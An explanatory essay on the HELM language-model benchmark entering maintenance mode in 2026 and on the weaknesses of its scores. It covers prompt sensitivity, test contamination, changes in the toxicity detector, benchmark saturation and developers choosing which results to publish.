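When Bommasani and colleagues launched HELM in 2022, they described it as a map of the world of language models, "continually updated over time". Those updates ended on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the leaderboards will receive no new evaluations and the software no new features. The maintainers also no longer have time to support research collaborations. The policy gives no reason for the move to maintenance mode.

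The code and the existing leaderboards stay online. Volunteers may fix serious bugs when they have time, as they did for HELM Arabic that same week. They also accept code from outsiders that adds widely used models and tests. A researcher can still run HELM on a new model, but the result will not appear on Stanford's leaderboards. Anyone may copy the software and develop it independently if they credit HELM and do not claim Stanford's endorsement. Stanford CRFM suggests that people who need active support move to other evaluation software.

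A comparison like the Future of Life Institute's will now go out of date as companies release new models, unless someone else runs the tests and pays for them. Readers would then have to decide whether to trust that evaluator, who might be one of the developers.

The old tests will also become harder to repeat. Stanford CRFM expects the core software to work for a long time, but many of the tests send their questions through a company's interface. If the company changes the request format its interface accepts, HELM's code for that model will stop working until a volunteer repairs it. If the company withdraws a closed model, outsiders will have to rely on the answers that HELM has already published. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open model's weights can run it again years later, though some tests of open models also depend on outside interfaces, for instance when a commercial model marks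 the answers.

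## Can HELM's scores be trusted as evidence about a model?

No new evaluations are planned, so HELM's value now rests mainly on the scores and answers it has already published. They are good evidence of how a model did on particular questions with a particular prompt, and they usually separate strong models from weak ones. They are weaker evidence about which of two similar models is better, or how either would behave in a real product.

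### One prompt for every model

HELM gives all models the same prompts to make the comparison fair, but a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. In 2022 Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT on HellaSwag, the commonsense test, in two ways. When they put each possible answer in a separate prompt, OPT scored 79.1%, which made it one of the most accurate models. When they listed the answers together, as in a multiple-choice exam, and added five solved examples, it scored 30.2%, little better than guessing. The method that worked best also differed from model to model, so either choice would have favoured some models over others. Liang and colleagues called this a "fundamental challenge" to standardising evaluation fairly.

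HELM uses simple, generic prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language, without special wording for each model. This aim is reasonable, but it means a HELM score partly measures how well a model handles HELM's format.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* made a similar complaint about the company's own model, Claude. Anthropic had trained Claude on text that labels the human's and the assistant's turns, and without those labels Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers. HELM left the labels out to treat all models alike, and Anthropic argued that this gave a "misleading impression" of Claude. Anthropic has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its account fits what the HELM team had found with OPT. Anthropic also reported that trivial changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could shift accuracy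 on MMLU by about 5%.

Anthropic also complained that HELM could take months to evaluate a new model. It attributed the delay to HELM's reliance on volunteers and a probable shortage of staff on both sides. By the time a score appeared, the developer might have replaced the model.

HELM Lite, released two months later, fixed part of the formatting problem. For tasks that need a written answer, Liang and colleagues added the same instruction to the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, which behave like chat assistants. The instruction was to work out the pattern from the examples and copy their format. The models' answers improved, though some correct ones still lost marks for format. Strict marking is more useful to a buyer who is building software than to someone who wants to know whether the model's answer was correct.

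Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much the choice of prompt matters. The team, which included HELM Lite co-author Yifan Mai, ran six models on seven HELM tests. They compared a common HELM prompt, which asks for an answer without step-by-step reasoning, with four alternatives. One of these asked the model to reason first, and two used software to search for better examples or instructions. With the best prompt for each model, average accuracy rose by about six percentage points, and the ranking changed on five of the seven tests. The table compares the top two models, OpenAI's o3 Mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

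| Test | o3 Mini, HELM prompt | Claude, HELM prompt | o3 Mini, best prompt | Claude, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.6% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 64.1% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 34.0% | 21.0% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Average of all seven tests | 70.9% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 69.8% |

The change of leader on MMLU-Pro could be chance, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. The MedCalc-Bench result is less likely to be chance, because a 13-point lead for o3 Mini disappeared. The lead probably disappeared because o3 Mini reasons before answering whatever the prompt, while Claude, as Aali and colleagues ran it, did so only when asked. Asking for reasoning produced almost all of the average improvement, and searching for better prompts added only about 0.1 points.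 Running each test both with and without a request to reason would therefore remove much of the unfairness without tailoring prompts to each model.

The prompt can also change how a small model compares with a large one. On MMLU-Pro with HELM's prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, a model about 18 times smaller, scored 44.9%. With the best prompt for each, Llama scored 68.5% and Qwen3 68.6%. A buyer who saw only the first two scores might have paid to run a much larger model for little or no gain on such questions.

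### Training on the test

Publishing the questions lets outsiders check a test, but it also lets developers train on it. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, did this deliberately. They took six small models, each with fewer than 250 million parameters (another word for weights), and trained them on HELM Lite's test questions. In one version of the experiment, they trained each model on nine tests and held back a tenth. (They counted HELM Lite's two versions of one question-answering test separately.)

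After this training, a 69-million-parameter version of BART, an older language model, scored 88.5% on MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on HELM's leaderboard in May 2025, had scored 80.9%. But when the team left OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, out of the training, all three sizes of BART scored zero on it, while Claude had scored 97.2%. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score above zero, so the BART models had probably not even learned to answer in the required form.

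This shows that a developer could cheat, but it is not evidence that any did, because Hasan and colleagues did not investigate the models on the leaderboard. They describe their experiment as a deliberate worst case. Cheating this crude would also be easy to spot. Their smallest BART model scored 90.6 on translation, where the best listed model had scored 26.2, and anyone reading the BART model's answers would probably have noticed how closely they matched the reference translations.

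If a developer had trained a large model on the test questions, this would be harder to detect, because the model would also do well on a test it had not seen and a few extra points on MMLU would not look suspicious. Contamination can also happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where many test questions appear. Liang and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they had a limited understanding of how much contamination affected their results.

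Hasan and colleagues recommend combining public tests with private or regularly changing ones. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes like the passages missing from HELM Arabic's prompts. They also don't stay entirely private, because testing a model through a company's interface means sending the company the questions.

There is also little evidence that secrecy keeps a test useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that private ones were no better than public ones at distinguishing the leading models. But only four of the 60 were private, too few to be conclusive. The comparison is also indirect, because the leading models can score similarly even if none of them has seen the questions.

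A better compromise might be to keep the current questions private until new questions replace them, then publish the old ones with the models' answers. Outsiders could then check the results, though late. Someone would have to pay for the new questions and for running older models on them, which HELM's volunteers can't afford to do.

### Scores that move

A model's score can change even when its answers stay the same. HELM measures toxicity with Perspective API, a detector that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs and has retrained from time to time. HELM added models gradually and did not rescore the earlier ones, so its leaderboard mixed scores from different versions of the detector.

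Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested how much this mattered. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, they ran the published answers of 37 models through the detector again. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic, although its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The rescoring hardly moved the least toxic models and mattered most in the middle and lower parts of the table, where scores were close together.

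The newer detector was probably better in some respects. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts, the toxicity score of a sentence introducing the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87, which counts as toxic, to 0.01. But scores from the old detector still can't be compared with scores from the new one. Pozzobon and colleagues suggested that HELM keep a fixed set of texts, rescore it whenever a new model joined the leaderboard, and rescore every model if the results had changed. The researchers could do their own check only because HELM, like several other projects, had published the models' answers.

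Soon nobody will be able to repeat HELM's toxicity measurement. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API, the detector HELM used. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this will make it impossible to reproduce or verify any benchmark that depends on the detector. They have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can go on studying it. Anyone can still run a different detector on HELM's published answers, but that would be a new measurement and could not confirm the original scores.

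Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that Perspective measured what its users thought it did. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but the people labelling its training examples could mark a comment as toxic if either part was true. A low toxicity score in HELM is therefore evidence that a model seldom produced text that Perspective flagged, but it doesn't establish whether readers would have found the text offensive.

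HELM's overall rankings also depend on the choice of tests. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's core set of 16, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again each time. The order often changed, and the top two models swapped places in 22% of draws, or 14% when the team counted each dataset separately instead of grouping related ones into scenarios. They concluded that HELM could not reliably identify the best model.

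This method treats HELM's scenarios as a random sample from many equally good ones, although Liang and colleagues chose them deliberately. The method is therefore a fair test of claims about general ability, but it matters less to a buyer who needs a model for one job and can look at the scenario closest to that job.

The number of questions made much less difference. With a tenth of the questions in each scenario, the ranking was nearly the same, and even with 400 times less computation the models still fell into the same small groups. Perlitz and colleagues used this result to design Flash-HELM, which first tests a new model on 20 questions per scenario and estimates its rank. If the model is clearly near the bottom, testing stops there. Otherwise testing continues with 50 questions, then 200, then 1,000, so only the strongest models need the full test. On seven models that the team had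 not used to design it, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to the originals with up to 200 times less computation. An evaluator with limited computation would do better to ask fewer questions per scenario and use more scenarios and more kinds of prompt.

### Tests that wear out

A fixed test becomes less useful as models improve, because the best ones end up with nearly the same score. Akhtar and colleagues call this saturation and measure it by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the random error to expect in that gap:

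Saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models, and n is the number of questions. The result is close to 1 when the models are hard to tell apart and close to 0 when they are easy to tell apart. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give 0.82, while 90% and 80% give 0.02. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a result of 0.7 or above, which counts as high or very high saturation.

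That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few huge tests do not dominate the results. With the full number, the two-point gap in the example would be far larger than chance would explain, and saturation would be almost zero. When they tried the full number on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the benchmarks' order changed little. Their results are therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

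Saturation can be good news. If a test measures a task well and all the best models pass it, they can probably do the task. But similar scores may hide differences, for example in robustness or calibration. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn in slides on the study that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulations may be especially vulnerable, because regulators often cannot update them as fast as the tests become outdated. HELM's leaderboards now have the same weakness.

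Using several metrics, as HELM Classic did, helps reveal problems that a single score can hide. Some of Anthropic's models got a perfect score for lack of bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they were not. HELM Classic reported accuracy on BBQ alongside bias, so a reader could have caught the same mistake.

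More metrics do not solve the harder problem of whether test results predict what happens when people use a model. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, including Bommasani, one of HELM's lead authors, argue that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to predicting this. They cite a review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations had considered how people interact with the AI. For example, a programming test can show that a model's code runs, but not that users will understand the code well enough to apply it correctly.

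Weidinger and colleagues point to medicine, where regulators combine trials before a drug's release with reports of harm afterwards. Reports to a US database helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and officials changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. For AI, Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to compare test results with what happens in use and then improve the tests. They argue from examples and comparisons with other industries, and do not measure how well HELM's scores predict performance in use. The link may be stronger than they suspect, but that assumption needs evidence, which HELM could not have supplied alone because it had no access to records of how people used the models.

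### What developers choose to publish

Buyers and regulators who don't use HELM's scores often have to rely on results that developers pick themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks in those announcements, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Developers also described the same benchmark as measuring different abilities, sometimes from one release to the next.

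Baack and colleagues conclude that companies choose benchmarks more to position their products in the market than to let people compare those products. The counts alone cannot establish a motive, since a company selling a coding model has an honest reason to feature coding tests. The study also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many models, where more comparable results may appear. Whatever the companies intended, someone relying on the announcements would have had few results on the same benchmarks to compare, much as the HELM team found in 2022.

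That supports HELM's original case for giving every model the same tests, though doing so doesn't fix the tests themselves. An outside evaluator also has less reason to hide an awkward result. Liang and colleagues published both of OPT's HellaSwag scores, whereas a company announcing the model could have reported only the 79.1%.
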